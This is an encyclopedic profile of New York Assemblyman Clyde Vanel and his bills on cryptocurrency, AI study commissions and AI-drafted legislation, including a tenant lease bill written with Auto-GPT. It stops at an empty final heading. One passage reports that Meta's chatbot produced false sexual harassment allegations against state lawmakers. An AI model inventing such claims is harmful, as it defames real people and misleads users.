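# Clyde Vanel: Queens lawyer and New York legislator on technology

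## From aviation and intellectual property law to the State Assembly

Clyde Vanel is a lawyer, business owner and Democratic politician from Cambria Heights, a neighborhood in southeast Queens, New York City. He won election to the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, in November 2016 and has represented the 33rd district since. As of the end of 2026, he chairs the Assembly's Committee on Banks and its Subcommittee on Internet and New Technology. His Assembly biography most prominently features three pieces of technology legislation: a commission on robotics, automation and artificial intelligence, a licensing scheme for high-risk AI systems, and a task force to study cryptocurrency and blockchain. He is also a member of the MIT AI Policy Forum.

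On November 3, 2026, Vanel won another two-year term with 29,821 of 32,610 votes, or 91.5%. His only opponent on the ballot, Oster Bryan, ran for the small Working Families Party and took 8.2%. About three quarters of the district's registered voters are Democrats, so the Democratic primary effectively decides the seat. Vanel had also beaten Bryan in the June primary, by 3,710 votes to 1,502. The margin was comfortable, but his 70.9% was his lowest share in the four primaries he has fought against Bryan.

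### Aviation, law and business

Vanel, the son of Haitian immigrants, first studied aviation. He earned an associate degree in aerospace technology and a bachelor's degree in aviation administration at Farmingdale State College on Long Island, where he was student government president. He then went to Boston University School of Law, where he was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Science & Technology Law*, the earliest sign in his record of an interest in how law deals with new technology.

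Pereira (2010), writing for a Queens newspaper, reported that Vanel graduated from law school in 2001, joined a Manhattan firm and started his own two years later. The Manhattan firm was apparently Fish & Neave, an intellectual property practice that the larger firm Ropes & Gray later acquired. Intellectual property law covers patents on inventions, trademarks on names and logos, and copyright. Pereira described the new firm's work as business law. DNAinfo's *Labor Union Leader Wins Primary for Jamaica City Council Seat* (2013) called Vanel an intellectual property lawyer. The Vanel Law Firm now practices both business and intellectual property law.

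Vanel has also run TrademarkReady.com, an online service for filing and protecting trademarks, and for five years he owned and operated Vanel on First, a restaurant and lounge in Lower Manhattan. He is a pilot and founded the New York Metro chapter of the Black Pilots of America, which introduces young people to flying. In 2012, he argued on his campaign website that it was hard to open, run and grow a business in New York, and that his years as a business attorney, restaurant owner and employer qualified him to address the problem.

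### Four defeats and a seat

Vanel lost four Democratic primaries before he won one. The table gives the final counts.

| Year | Office | Vanel | Share | Nearest rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | City Council, 27th district | 3,300 | 35.9% | Leroy Comrie, 5,876 | Lost |
| 2010 | Assembly, 33rd district | 1,773 | 33.4% | Barbara Clark, 3,539 | Lost |
| 2012 | Assembly, 33rd district | 1,807 | 36.2% | Barbara Clark, 3,184 | Lost |
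| 2013 | City Council, 27th district | 3,521 | 21.5% | Daneek Miller, 3,982 | Lost |
| 2016 | Assembly, 33rd district | 1,822 | 32.3% | Nantasha Williams, 1,590 | Won |
| 2018 | Assembly, 33rd district | 11,274 | 79.7% | Oster Bryan, 2,849 | Won |
| 2020 | Assembly, 33rd district | 11,466 | 85.4% | Oster Bryan, 1,927 | Won |
| 2022 | Assembly, 33rd district | 5,806 | 85.4% | Oster Bryan, 972 | Won |
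| 2026 | Assembly, 33rd district | 3,710 | 70.9% | Oster Bryan, 1,502 | Won |

Some older figures still in circulation give Vanel a slightly larger share of the vote than the official ones. In 2009 he was the only challenger left on the ballot against Comrie, a sitting councilman, after two others lost their places, as Gotham Gazette's *It's Down to One Opponent for Comrie* reported before the vote. QNS's *Comrie handily defeats challenger in 27th CD* (2009) put the result at 62% to 38%, which is still cited, but the certified count in the New York City Board of Elections' *Statement and Return Report for Certification* (2009) works out at 64% to 36%. The usual figure for 2010 is 63% to 37%, but Clark won by almost exactly two to one.

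Clark had held the Assembly seat since 1987. Vanel ran against her in 2010 mostly on local issues. He criticized her for backing Mayor Michael Bloomberg for a third term and argued that the community had not improved during her years in office. He told Pereira that his first campaign taught him that nothing beats knocking on doors. After losing to her again in 2012, he stayed in the race through November on his own ballot line, More Jobs, and got 4,093 votes, or 10.6%.

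In 2013, Vanel was one of six Democrats who ran for Comrie's open council seat, and he lost to Daneek Miller, a labor union leader, by only 461 votes. The New York City Board of Elections' *Statement and Return Report for Certification* (2013) breaks down the vote by Assembly district. Vanel came first in the part of the council district inside Assembly District 33, with 2,788 votes to Miller's 2,258, but got only 568 of 5,271 votes in the part inside District 29. Nearly four fifths of his votes came from District 33, where he had already run for the Assembly twice, so he had a base there whenever the Assembly seat came open.

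The Assembly seat came open in February 2016, when Barbara Clark died in office. Five Democrats ran in the September primary. The party organization endorsed Bryan Block, who chaired a local community board, but he came third. Donachie (2016), in *Vanel wins race to fill Assembly seat long held by Barbara Clark*, reported that Vanel had 31.7% of the vote on unofficial returns. His final share was 32.3%, and he won by 232 votes over Nantasha Williams, chief of staff to a Brooklyn assemblywoman. In the November general election, the New York City Board of Elections (2016) certified 40,212 votes for him, about 88% of the total. He has not had a close race since, and there was no primary in 2024.

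Vanel ran once for higher office. In December 2021 he entered the race for state attorney general, an open seat because the incumbent, Letitia James, was running for governor. Kaye's *Queens lawmaker enters AG race* lists the four issues of his campaign: protecting homeowners and tenants from predatory lending and eviction, closing the digital divide, pursuing online and telephone scams aimed at the elderly, and holding polluters accountable for environmental harm. James then dropped her bid for governor to seek re-election, and Vanel withdrew.

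### How a bill becomes law in New York

Vanel's ability to act on technology depends on the procedures of the New York State Legislature, which consists of a 150-member Assembly and a 63-member Senate. Any member may introduce a bill. A senator often introduces the same text in the Senate under a separate number, making the two companion bills. Each bill goes first to a standing committee, a permanent panel responsible for a subject such as banks, labor or health. The committee can approve the bill, vote it down or never take it up. A bill that spends money or creates penalties usually has to clear another committee before the full house votes.

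Both houses must pass identical text before a bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. The houses can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each, but they rarely do. The Legislature works in two-year sessions that match its members' terms. A bill that has not passed by the end of the second year dies, and a sponsor who still wants it must reintroduce it under a new number and start over in committee. This is why so many technology bills appear under several numbers.

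Most bills never pass. In 2019 the Senate's technology committee received nine bills, and only the bill for a commission on AI and robotics passed both houses, according to the New York State Senate's *2019 Internet and Technology Committee Annual Report* (2019). CoinDesk's *Blockchain Bills Are Advancing in the New York State Senate* (2020) covers two other bills from that committee, both sponsored by its chair, Senator Diane Savino of Staten Island. Earlier versions had failed in the 2017–2018 session. By February 2020 the committee had approved the new versions, but they still had to pass the full Senate and then the Assembly.

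The Assembly has no such committee, only Vanel's subcommittee. When the subcommittee approves a bill, it must refer it to another committee, whose chair may have other priorities. Barbara O'Neill, an adviser to Savino, told CoinDesk that the process was "a little bit more awkward" and that the subcommittee's bills ended up "all over the place." The extra step can slow or stop a low-priority bill. As subcommittee chair, Vanel can examine bills, bring in experts and urge colleagues to pay attention, and like any member he can sponsor any bill he likes, but he cannot use the subcommittee to send a technology bill directly to the full Assembly.

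The chair of a standing committee has more power because he or she largely decides which bills the committee considers, and bills in its field normally have to pass the committee. Vanel has chaired a standing committee only in the later part of his career.

### From infrastructure to the internet

Vanel campaigned on general issues rather than technology. Ballotpedia's *Clyde Vanel* preserves the issues listed on his campaign websites: jobs, small business and education in both 2012 and 2016, and also ethics reform and the fair allocation of public money in 2012. His first committee seats, in 2017, were also general: Banks; Children and Families; Corporations, Authorities and Commissions; Election Law; and Small Business.

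Vanel's first chairmanship was of a subcommittee on infrastructure. According to a video title in the New York State Assembly's archive, he would "focus on aviation" in the post, which fit his background as a pilot with two aviation degrees. The announcement is undated, but the archive seems to run from newest to oldest. That order places the appointment in spring 2017, after that year's budget debate and before a hearing that the Assembly dates to May 11, where Vanel questioned the head of Amtrak about derailments and repairs at Penn Station. It also places a video on universal broadband slightly before the appointment, so he was already interested in internet access.

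By the fall, Vanel was discussing the two subjects together, under the heading "Infrastructure and Technology" in his constituent newsletter, *Assemblyman Clyde Vanel Reports to the Community* (Vanel, 2017). He described a San Francisco conference on 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks, and said the state had to be ready for it. In the same paragraph, he said he would be reviewing digital currency and blockchain. A blockchain is a shared digital record that many computers keep at once, built so that past entries are hard to alter. Cryptocurrency is digital money, such as Bitcoin, whose ownership and transfers are usually recorded on a blockchain. Vanel took to the subject quickly. The New York State Assembly's list of his publications includes a piece on Bitcoin ATMs from October 2017 and one from that December explaining blockchain through *Game of Thrones*. His first blockchain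 bills date from the same year.

When Vanel became chairman of the Subcommittee on Internet and New Technology is harder to date. The Assembly's announcements of chairs for 2018 and 2019 leave out subcommittees. City & State's *The state Legislature is waking up to the importance of tech* (2019), a joint profile of Vanel and Savino, is the best evidence. It reported that he was entering his second term as chairman that January. Terms last two years, so his first must have fallen in the 2017–2018 session. "When I got to the Assembly, we didn't even have that subcommittee," Vanel told the magazine, and he credited Speaker Carl Heastie with supporting it.

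That profile comes closest to his own account of why he took up the subject, though in it he talks more about the Legislature's ignorance than his own history. "I have some members that still don't use an ATM machine," he said, explaining why nobody had set up a technology committee before. He wanted policy to anticipate new technology instead of reacting to it, and he worried about the jobs automation would eliminate even as it created others. He mostly favored Amazon's plan to build a headquarters in Queens, which several other politicians from the borough opposed, but said he would watch whether New Yorkers benefited.

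Vanel does not trace any of this in the interview to flying, to patents and trademarks, or to the law journal. The background surely helped, since a lawyer who has edited a technology journal and runs an internet business will find blockchain less intimidating than most legislators do. But the dates fit a more ordinary explanation just as well, in which a new member with an infrastructure post moved from broadband and 5G to digital currency and found no other legislators working on it. His concern with jobs and small business, at least, dates from his early campaigns.

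Aviation came up again once, in City & State's interview *New York is taking its time on tech*, which the New York State Assembly lists under November 6, 2019. Asked about other big plans, Vanel proposed a New York State space program. He argued that Long Island and upstate New York had once been leaders in aerospace, and that the state could win companies back by working with private business and training workers at its public universities. Most of the interview was about digital currency and AI. Vanel was not yet addressing generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a request. He took it up later, when he sponsored a bill that an AI program had drafted.

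The Senate turned its own technology panel into a full committee in 2019. Savino's staff hoped the Assembly would follow, but it has not. Vanel advanced through other committees instead. *Assemblymember Clyde Vanel*, an older biography from the Business Council of New York State, lists him as chair of both the Committee on Oversight, Analysis and Investigation and the technology subcommittee. Thomas Abinanti chaired the oversight committee in 2019, and Kaye's article of late 2021 mentions only the subcommittee among Vanel's posts. Vanel therefore most likely became oversight chair on January 4, 2023, when Heastie named a new set of chairs (Botello, 2023, *Speaker Heastie announces leadership for new legislative session*).

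Pamela Hunter had to give up the chair of the Banks Committee in January 2025, when Heastie made her speaker pro tempore, the member who regularly runs floor proceedings. City & State's *New year, new committee chairs* (2025) reported that Vanel would replace her and leave Oversight to Jonathan Jacobson. He kept the technology subcommittee. QNS's *Southeast Queens assembly members celebrate major committee appointments* described the two posts together as oversight of financial innovation and technology, and Capitol Pressroom's *Old faces in new places in the legislature* raised the question of whether he would now take on the new financial tools of recent years. Vanel had sat on the Banks Committee as a newcomer in 2017, the year he began writing about Bitcoin, and as chair he now decided what it would take up.

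## Study commissions on cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence

Vanel has usually asked the state to study a new technology before proposing rules for it. He has sought to do this through study commissions, or task forces, which are temporary appointed bodies that investigate a subject and report to the governor and Legislature but have no power to regulate. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed bills creating two of them, one on digital currency and one on AI, but neither seems to have produced a report. Governor Kathy Hochul, who took office in 2021, has vetoed a new cryptocurrency task force four times and a new AI commission once.

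| Year | Cryptocurrency task force | AI, robotics and automation commission |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A8783-B: signed December 21 | A8821: did not pass |
| 2019 | | A1746-C/S3971-B: signed July 24 |
| 2022 | A9275/S8343: vetoed | |
| 2023 | A954/S1891: vetoed November 17 | A4969/S6402: vetoed November 17 |
| 2024 | A9507/S8136-A: vetoed | A9559/S8138-A: passed the Senate only |
| 2025 | A3279-A/S4728-A: vetoed December 5 | A3361: passed the Assembly only |
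| 2026 | | A3361: passed the Assembly again |

### The blockchain bills of 2017

Vanel introduced four blockchain bills in late 2017, three of which called for studies. The fourth, according to the news site Unlock Blockchain, would have defined "blockchain technology" and "smart contract" in state law and settled the legal standing of signatures stored on a blockchain. (A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that automatically carries out an agreement's terms.) In 2019, a bill by Senator Savino to recognize blockchain signatures passed the Senate but went no further that year.

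Another of the four bills would have given the State Board of Elections 12 months to find out whether a blockchain could reduce voter fraud, protect voter records and speed up the sharing of results. A third would have set up a task force on whether the state government should store and share its own records on a blockchain. The fourth, A8783, became law and created the digital currency task force.

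A8783 changed considerably after its first draft, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8783B* (2017). Under that draft, the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, would have set up a ten-member body to examine digital currencies in New York and identify their effects on financial markets. The body would also have reviewed the BitLicense, the license New York created for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, and recommended ways to "further utilize" digital currencies. It was odd to include this last task before any study had shown that the state should use digital currencies more.

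In May 2018, Vanel replaced this with a nine-member task force created by the Legislature. The governor would appoint three members and the legislative leaders six, all unpaid. The Assembly passed the bill on June 11, recalled it three days later for another amendment, and passed it again on June 18. The Senate passed it the next day, and Cuomo signed it on December 21.

The final law also covered effects on local taxes and energy consumption, according to StateScoop's *New York's 'Crypto Task Force' seeks to balance economic development*. The report was due on December 15, 2020. StateScoop noted that Colorado and Connecticut had already formed similar groups, although The Daily Hodl's *New York Lawmakers Highlight Potential of Bitcoin, Ethereum, Ripple and Litecoin* (2019) called the task force the first in the United States.

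Vanel told StateScoop that he wanted to know whether the government should treat cryptocurrency as a currency or a commodity, how the state should treat companies that use blockchains for something other than digital money, and whether New Yorkers could pay taxes with cryptocurrency, as Ohio had recently allowed. He argued that New York, as the country's financial capital, should lead in regulating financial technology. He also said that he had bought some bitcoin and that his investments were "doing all right."

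The BitLicense was the most practical of these subjects. Vanel defended it as protection against theft from badly secured exchanges, where customers buy, sell and often store cryptocurrency, but he acknowledged that many people saw it as heavy-handed. Critics had some evidence on their side. By January 2019, regulators had granted only 15 licenses on 36 applications, The Daily Hodl reported, and the exchanges ShapeShift and Kraken had left for other jurisdictions. A study could have tested whether the license was keeping out bad companies or companies in general. But when StateScoop raised the idea of reforming it, Vanel answered "that isn't happening," so it was unclear what the task force could have changed.

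He made broader claims about blockchain in government. He thought it could have prevented the improper removal of 117,000 Brooklyn voters from the rolls, a 2016 scandal at the city's Board of Elections, and he complained that constituents kept getting official mail for parents who had died years before. This part of his case is weaker, because a blockchain would make a wrongful removal easier to trace but would not stop an authorized official from removing the wrong names. The mail for dead parents arrives because agencies do not share data, and an ordinary shared database would fix that.

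The task force may never have met. By 2022, less than two years after its report was due, the Legislature had passed a bill for another task force with nearly the same purpose. A year later, The Business Council of New York State's *S.1891 (Sanders) / A.954 (Vanel)*, a memo supporting the next version of the bill, described the new task force as building on the BitLicense rules and did not mention an earlier one or its findings. This circumstantial evidence makes a finished report very unlikely, though some members may have taken their seats.

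### Who answers for a robot

The AI commission went through a similar revision. An early draft, in the New York State Senate's *A1746A* (2019), gave it 11 seats and seven questions to study. The final text let the chancellors of New York's two public university systems, SUNY and CUNY, appoint one member each, and added an eighth question, on how government could use AI. Savino carried the companion bill in the Senate, and Cuomo signed the law on July 24, 2019.

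The eight questions appear in the New York State Senate's *An act creating a temporary state commission to study and investigate* (2019). Some of them concerned what New York law already covered, what other states had done and whether it would work in New York, how automation would affect jobs, and how any proposed rules would affect the technology industry.

- **Liability.** The commission was to examine criminal and civil liability for "violations of law caused by entities equipped with artificial intelligence." Serious crimes normally require a guilty state of mind, and a machine has none that a court would recognize. Civil courts usually ask who was careless or who sold a defective product, and with a robot that learns after it leaves the factory, the designer, the builder and the owner can all plausibly blame each other.
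- **Confidential information.** The question covered both acquiring and disclosing it, so it took in systems that collect private data as well as systems that leak it.
- **Weapons.** The commission was to consider restrictions on AI, robotics and automation in weaponry. The military is a federal matter, so in practice the state's decisions would mostly have concerned the police and private owners.

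In the Legislature's debate, members also asked whether a robot's builder, owner or designer would be liable if it killed someone. "It's not too far from us," Vanel said that May, according to Newsday. He wanted the state to be ready for the jobs and opportunities AI would bring, while keeping "ethical, moral and privacy issues" at the forefront.

Cuomo was to fill five of the 13 seats. Senate Majority Leader Andrea Stewart-Cousins and Speaker Carl Heastie had two each, and the Republican leaders of the two houses, John Flanagan and Brian Kolb, had one each, as did the two university chancellors. Cuomo promised meetings with business, nonprofit, academic and government groups in an announcement that the Lansing Star reprinted. The commission had to report by December 1, 2020, and the law expired at the end of that month.

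No members' names, meeting dates or report have come to light. The annual report of Savino's committee, dated December 31, 2019, five months after the signing, listed the law among the year's achievements but did not mention appointments. *An act creating a temporary state commission to study and investigate* (New York State Senate, 2023), the bill Vanel introduced in February 2023, repeats the eight questions word for word and keeps the 13 seats. The main change was the expiry date, now the end of 2024. The repetition is stronger evidence that the first commission did not answer the questions, since there would have been little reason to ask all eight again if it had.

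The COVID-19 pandemic is an excuse for both bodies, since it had dominated state government from March 2020 and their reports were due that December. But by March, the cryptocurrency task force had already had more than a year, and the AI commission about seven months.

The 2023 bill, A4969, passed the Assembly 145 to 0 on May 30 and the Senate 62 to 0 on June 8, according to LegiScan's *NY A04969* (2023). Senator James Sanders of Queens sponsored the companion bill. In an October interview with City & State (2023), Vanel was asked whether the task force had met yet, and he replied that the bill was still on the governor's desk. By then he had also introduced his bill to license high-risk AI, without waiting for the commission.

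### Hochul's vetoes

Hochul had already vetoed the cryptocurrency task force once on grounds of cost, in November 2022, soon after signing a two-year moratorium on some cryptocurrency mining (City & State, 2022). Mining is the energy-intensive computing that some cryptocurrencies use to verify transactions, and the moratorium followed complaints about old fossil-fuel power plants reopening to supply it.

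Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed both of Vanel's proposed study groups on November 17, 2023. The new cryptocurrency task force would have had 16 members and a report due at the end of 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *Hochul Vetoes New York Bill To Study Crypto Impact on Tax Receipts* (2023) listed its subjects, including tax receipts, the number of currencies trading and their market shares, and the energy used in mining.

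Hochul explained her vetoes in a joint message. City & State's *On commissions and task forces, Hochul again issues dozens of vetoes* (2023) reported that she rejected 32 bills for commissions, studies, offices and reports, which she said would cost a total of $35 million that the state had not budgeted. She praised the bills' aims but warned of "significant staffing and other programmatic burdens on State agencies," and said the Legislature should raise such proposals in the budget process. She told agencies to pursue the bills' goals where they could with the money they had.

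The AI bill was almost certainly one of the 32. MultiState's *AI policy overview New York* includes it in the governor's "sweeping set of vetoes" of study commissions that fall. The official numbering is consistent with this, since the AI veto is memo 51 and the cryptocurrency veto, from the same day, is memo 71.

It is unclear how much the AI commission would have cost. Hochul gave no figures for individual bills, and many sponsors listed the cost in their memos as "TBD" or "undetermined." The average for the 32 bills was about $1.1 million, which looks high for a commission of 13 unpaid members who could claim only their expenses, although staff time could add up.

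Patrick Orecki of the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, told City & State that vetoing unbudgeted midyear spending was valid and common, and that lawmakers should do more to price their bills. But he thought at least one bill in the batch, which would have required publishing home care data the Health Department already collected, should have cost nothing extra. Assemblymember Harvey Epstein called the veto of his own bill, which required a yearly report on climate spending, "very confusing" because he did not think it belonged with the study commissions. The Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade group, called the loss of the cryptocurrency task force "a missed opportunity."

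Besides money, control of the AI commission may have been a reason for Governor Kathy Hochul's veto. Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Kathy Hochul Vetoes Bill Forming AI Study Commission* (2023) reported that New York governors traditionally dislike bills that assign studies to bodies they do not control, and the governor would have picked only five of the commission's 13 members. By then, at least seven other states and Puerto Rico had approved AI studies of some kind.

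Hochul has not applied the budget rule consistently. In November 2024 she vetoed 29 more bills for studies and commissions, which would have cost an estimated $24 million. Capitol Pressroom's *Hochul nixes 29 task forces, commissions, reports* (2024) pointed out that she had found tens of millions of dollars for unexpected transit costs that year, and had approved a reparations commission and a child poverty council through standalone bills. The cryptocurrency task force bill failed again in 2024, probably as one of these 29 vetoes.

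Studies and commissions have sometimes gone through the budget. A museum study that Hochul vetoed in 2022 was included in the next budget, and in 2023 she signed a bill for an Asian American and Pacific Islander commission because the budget already had money for it. A commission on affordable housing, which she had also vetoed in 2022, was in both houses' budget proposals but not in the final deal. An override would be simpler in theory. The AI bill's votes were far above the two-thirds needed in each house, but Capitol Pressroom noted in 2024 that the Legislature had not attempted an override in six years of one-party rule.

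### The Banks chair's bill and the stalled commission

Vanel was in a stronger position in 2025 because his new cryptocurrency bill, A3279, went first to the Banks Committee, which he now chaired. The committee amended it on April 23 and sent it on a week later. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3279A* (2025), put the task force inside the Department of Financial Services and added the state's tax commissioner. It also cut the governor's appointees from seven to six. She could have chosen two of the original seven freely, but all six now had to be specific officials or representatives of fields such as finance, conservation and economics.

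Both houses passed the bill within about a week, on May 28 and June 4. Hochul vetoed it on December 5, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3279* (2025). The date and subject match a group of 18 commission and task force bills in Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs some, vetoes nearly 50 bills amid year-end push* (2025). Hochul said the 18 bills would cost about $30 million, an average of about $1.7 million each, double the previous year's average. In her message, she reminded lawmakers that she had raised the same objection in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Chairing the committee helped Vanel get the bill through it, though that step had never been the main obstacle.

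Later versions of the AI commission bill stalled earlier in the process. In 2024 the Senate passed a version that added a 14th seat, but it stopped in the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology. Vanel's A3361, which would create a 14-member commission including an appointee of the attorney general, passed the Assembly on May 12, 2025, but died in the Senate when the second year of the session began. The Assembly passed it again on January 28, 2026, and PolicyRisk's *NY A3361 2025* (2025) still showed it in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee in June.

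By then the bill's timetable was very tight. BillTrack50's *NY A03361* (2025) gives an expiry date of December 31, 2026, with the report due at least 30 days earlier. Even if the Senate had passed the bill that June, the commission would have had at most six months to fill 14 seats, hold hearings and write its report. If the Senate did not vote before the session ended, Vanel would need a new bill with new dates in 2027.

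### Is it worth studying first?

Vanel's argument for studying first is reasonable. Most legislators know little about these technologies, and a rule written without understanding them can do damage that is hard to undo. The BitLicense is a fair example, since New York regulated cryptocurrency early and then spent years arguing about whether the rule had driven companies away. A study is also easy to agree on, and the votes for the AI bill were unanimous. But this agreement means little, because a legislator who would oppose any particular rule on liability can still vote for a commission to study the subject, and an industry group can support a study without accepting any limits on its members.

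There is little sign that study commissions have delayed real rules in New York, a common objection to them. Hochul signed the mining moratorium without a task force report. MultiState describes AI provisions in the 2025 budget and a state law that restricts how government agencies use automated decision-making systems. Legislators passed these without waiting for Vanel's commission, and Vanel introduced his own licensing bill without waiting for it either.

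The objection that such bodies never meet is much stronger. Two laws and years of further bills have produced no known findings on either subject. This is partly because of how the bodies are designed. About seven officials must appoint a dozen or more unpaid members, and each body expires on a fixed date. If a few officials are slow to choose, most of the time is gone before the first meeting.

Commissions under the governor's control can stall too. In March 2026 Hochul announced the FutureWorks Commission to advise her on AI and the workforce. City & State's *Hochul, DiNapoli want more information on AI's threat and benefits* (2026) noted that FutureWorks had no deadline, and that her 2023 commission on health care still had not published a report due by the end of 2024. Hochul promised "real, tangible recommendations" from FutureWorks, which has begun to fill its 20 seats. *Cornell labor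 expert tapped for New York commission on AI and workforce* (2026) reported that Alexander Colvin, dean of Cornell's labor relations school, would be a member.

Lawmakers and other officials also have faster ways to learn. Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and the workforce in October 2023, while A4969 was still awaiting Hochul's action. In early 2026 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, wrote to 100 companies held by the state pension fund to ask how AI was changing their workforces. Within about a month several, including IBM and Visa, had asked to meet. Neither step needed the governor's signature, and Vanel's subcommittee could hold hearings of its own. Jobs are now the best-covered of the eight questions from 2019. FutureWorks, as Hochul announced it, centers on employment, so there is still no commission to study who is responsible when a robot kills someone.

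## Generative AI: a bill drafted with it and bills about its errors

In spring 2023, while Vanel's bill for a second AI commission was before the Assembly, his office asked an AI program to find something missing from New York law and write a bill to fix it. The resulting bill, A6896, would have given tenants the right to a copy of their lease, but it never came to a vote. A year later, Meta's chatbot generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including Vanel. He and Senator Kristen Gonzalez responded with a bill to make AI companies warn users about errors. It passed both houses in 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that November.

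### How Auto-GPT wrote a housing bill

Vanel's office used Auto-GPT, an early AI agent. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a user's goal. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, Auto-GPT ran in a loop. The model behind ChatGPT proposed a step, such as a web search, and the program carried it out and sent the result back to the model, which proposed another step.

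Tyler Fritzhand, Vanel's legislative director, told Fast Company how staff drafted the bill, and Gizmodo's *NY Lawmaker Uses AI to Write Housing Bill* repeated his account. Staff told Auto-GPT to research New York law, find a gap, and write both a bill and the memorandum justifying it. They set some parameters and let the program run for a few hours, which cost a few dollars. It produced several bills. One was meant to close loopholes in the state's gun laws, but Fritzhand found it too wonky.

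People had more influence on the bill than "written by AI" suggests. Staff chose the lease bill over the others and had to refine their first, very broad question about gaps in the law, according to City & State's *New York Assembly member claims to have introduced the first bill*. Neither article gives the wording of the prompt or identifies the sentences staff changed afterwards.

The bill is a few lines long. *New York Assembly Bill A06511* (2025), the version Vanel reintroduced that year, requires a landlord to supply a copy of the lease within 30 calendar days of a tenant's written request. The duty lapses if the tenant asks more than twice in a calendar year. The bill sets no penalty for a landlord who ignores the request.

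Vanel attached a disclosure to A6896 that described the bill and its memo as "researched and written by artificial intelligence" and added that humans had reviewed and refined the accuracy and language. His office promised the same notice on every bill for which AI did the research and drafting "without significant human intervention." This standard is loose, because a bill that staff rewrote heavily would not need the notice, even if its subject came from an AI program.

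### What the program found, and whether it was first

Vanel gave City & State two accounts of how Auto-GPT came up with the idea. In July 2023, he said that it had "scoured the internet and scoured the research," but he did not know whether it had got the idea from other states' laws. In October, he went much further in City & State's *AI can be used to provide better services for New Yorkers*, saying that the program had found a gap that was "not on the internet or anywhere" and that he was amazed by "that level of thinking."

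The two accounts are partly compatible. A program could search the internet, find a tenant's right in one state's law and identify its absence from New York's, even if no article pointed out the difference. But the idea was not new, since California's Civil Code already required landlords to give tenants a copy of the lease, and another copy each year on request. The July account is more believable, because Vanel gave it sooner after the event and admitted what he did not know. A log of the program's searches would settle the matter, but he mentioned none in either interview.

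The October interview also gives the wrong date for the bill. Open States' *A 6896* (2023) shows that Vanel introduced it on May 8, not in July, when he publicized the experiment in a press release. The bill went to the Housing Committee, and went there again in January 2024, when the second year of the session began.

Vanel's claim to have introduced the first bill written by AI is wrong. In January 2023, months before Vanel's A6896, Massachusetts State Senator Barry Finegold filed a bill to regulate generative AI and stated in its title that ChatGPT had helped draft it. That same month, Congressman Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Lieu called it the first federal legislation written by AI.

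Vanel's may be the first American bill whose subject was suggested by an AI program, though his staff chose it from several. Finegold and Lieu had already decided what their bills would be about. Vanel's bill never became law. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) identifies a 2023 ordinance on replacing water meters in Porto Alegre, Brazil, as the first AI-written law. Council member Ramiro Rosário used ChatGPT to write it but did not disclose this, and the council passed it unanimously.

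### Who should write the laws

Some of Vanel's colleagues objected to the method. He quoted them as saying, "We're elected, not computer programs." He replied that he did not write bills without a word processor either, and that a bill "from Mars" would still have to pass committees and both houses and get the governor's signature. When the interviewer asked how this differed from advocates handing legislators ready-made bills, Vanel said he did not take such bills himself, but anyone comfortable with the practice had no grounds to complain about ChatGPT.

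The reply about procedure is a good one. Voters can hold Vanel responsible for any bill with his name on it, whoever typed it, and his disclosure told them more than most legislators reveal about a lobbyist's draft. The word processor is a poor comparison, because a legislator who uses one still chooses what the bill is about. Vanel handed over the choice of which problems deserve a law, which is arguably the most political part of a legislator's job.

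The program did not do that part very well. Yahoo's *AI Was Used To Address Housing Crisis* collects housing specialists' reactions, given to the New York Times and Fast Company. Linda Rosenthal, who chaired the Assembly Housing Committee and so had a large say in whether the bill advanced, said it failed to reflect "what the housing crisis is all about." James Fishman, a lawyer, noted that without enforcement the bill would mostly help tenants whose landlords were willing to comply anyway. Ellen Davidson of the Legal Aid Society called it "a perfectly fine piece of drafting" on an issue "that seemingly nobody asked for."

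Vanel stood behind the bill but told City & State, "It's not the Magna Carta." His office knew that the issue was not a priority for tenant groups but thought the program might have found something the groups had missed. Phil Siegel, founder of the nonprofit CAPTRS, blamed the prompt, because a request to find a gap in the law doesn't mention what tenants need. He thought a request based on tenants' complaints might have produced something more useful. He seems right, since the law has many harmless gaps and the task, as Fritzhand described it, did not include an instruction to look for one that hurt many people.

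Vanel's main defense was that people who make policy on a technology should use it. "We can't be Luddites," he told the New York Times. He wanted to learn what the tools could do, where they failed and how they would affect workers, including staff in the Legislature's bill drafting office. He called current AI a tool, not a replacement, and said people who wrote with it should get credit and citations right. As of that October he had not repeated the experiment, though he planned to use the tools more.

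He also argued that the state already relied on AI, citing the cameras that ticket drivers for speeding and running red lights, the toll systems that replaced booth operators, and the noise detectors that New York City was about to introduce. He presented all of these as better service, but acknowledged that the tolls had implications for jobs and that drivers were angry about the cameras. They are odd examples of better service, since most are machines that fine people. They also have little in common with a program that drafts laws, because a camera applies a rule that legislators have already made.

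Vanel reintroduced the lease bill as A6511 on March 5, 2025. The New York State Assembly's *A06511 Summary* lists him as the only sponsor and shows no Senate companion bill. The bill went back to the Housing Committee on January 7, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06511* (2025), and will expire when the session ends at the end of the year.

By then it was fairly common for legislators to use AI. McQue describes Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, using it to summarize bills, compare other states' laws and suggest changes to drafts, which she then shows to another person. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that AI might do better than some of the 20-year-old interns who write much legislation, but he worried that models trained on existing laws would push new laws towards past practice. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania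 doubted that the models could supply the policy judgment a good law needs. Davidson said something similar about A6896.

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced a constitutional amendment to stop AI from replacing human decisions in the state's legislative process. It would invalidate any law found to have been drafted by a machine, according to Focal News' *California Assemblymember Maggy Krell Proposes Constitutional Amendment to Bar AI* (2026). A rule like this could discourage openness like Vanel's, because his disclosure would be the best evidence against his own bill, while a legislator who kept quiet, as Rosário did, would probably not be caught.

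### A notice that AI may be wrong

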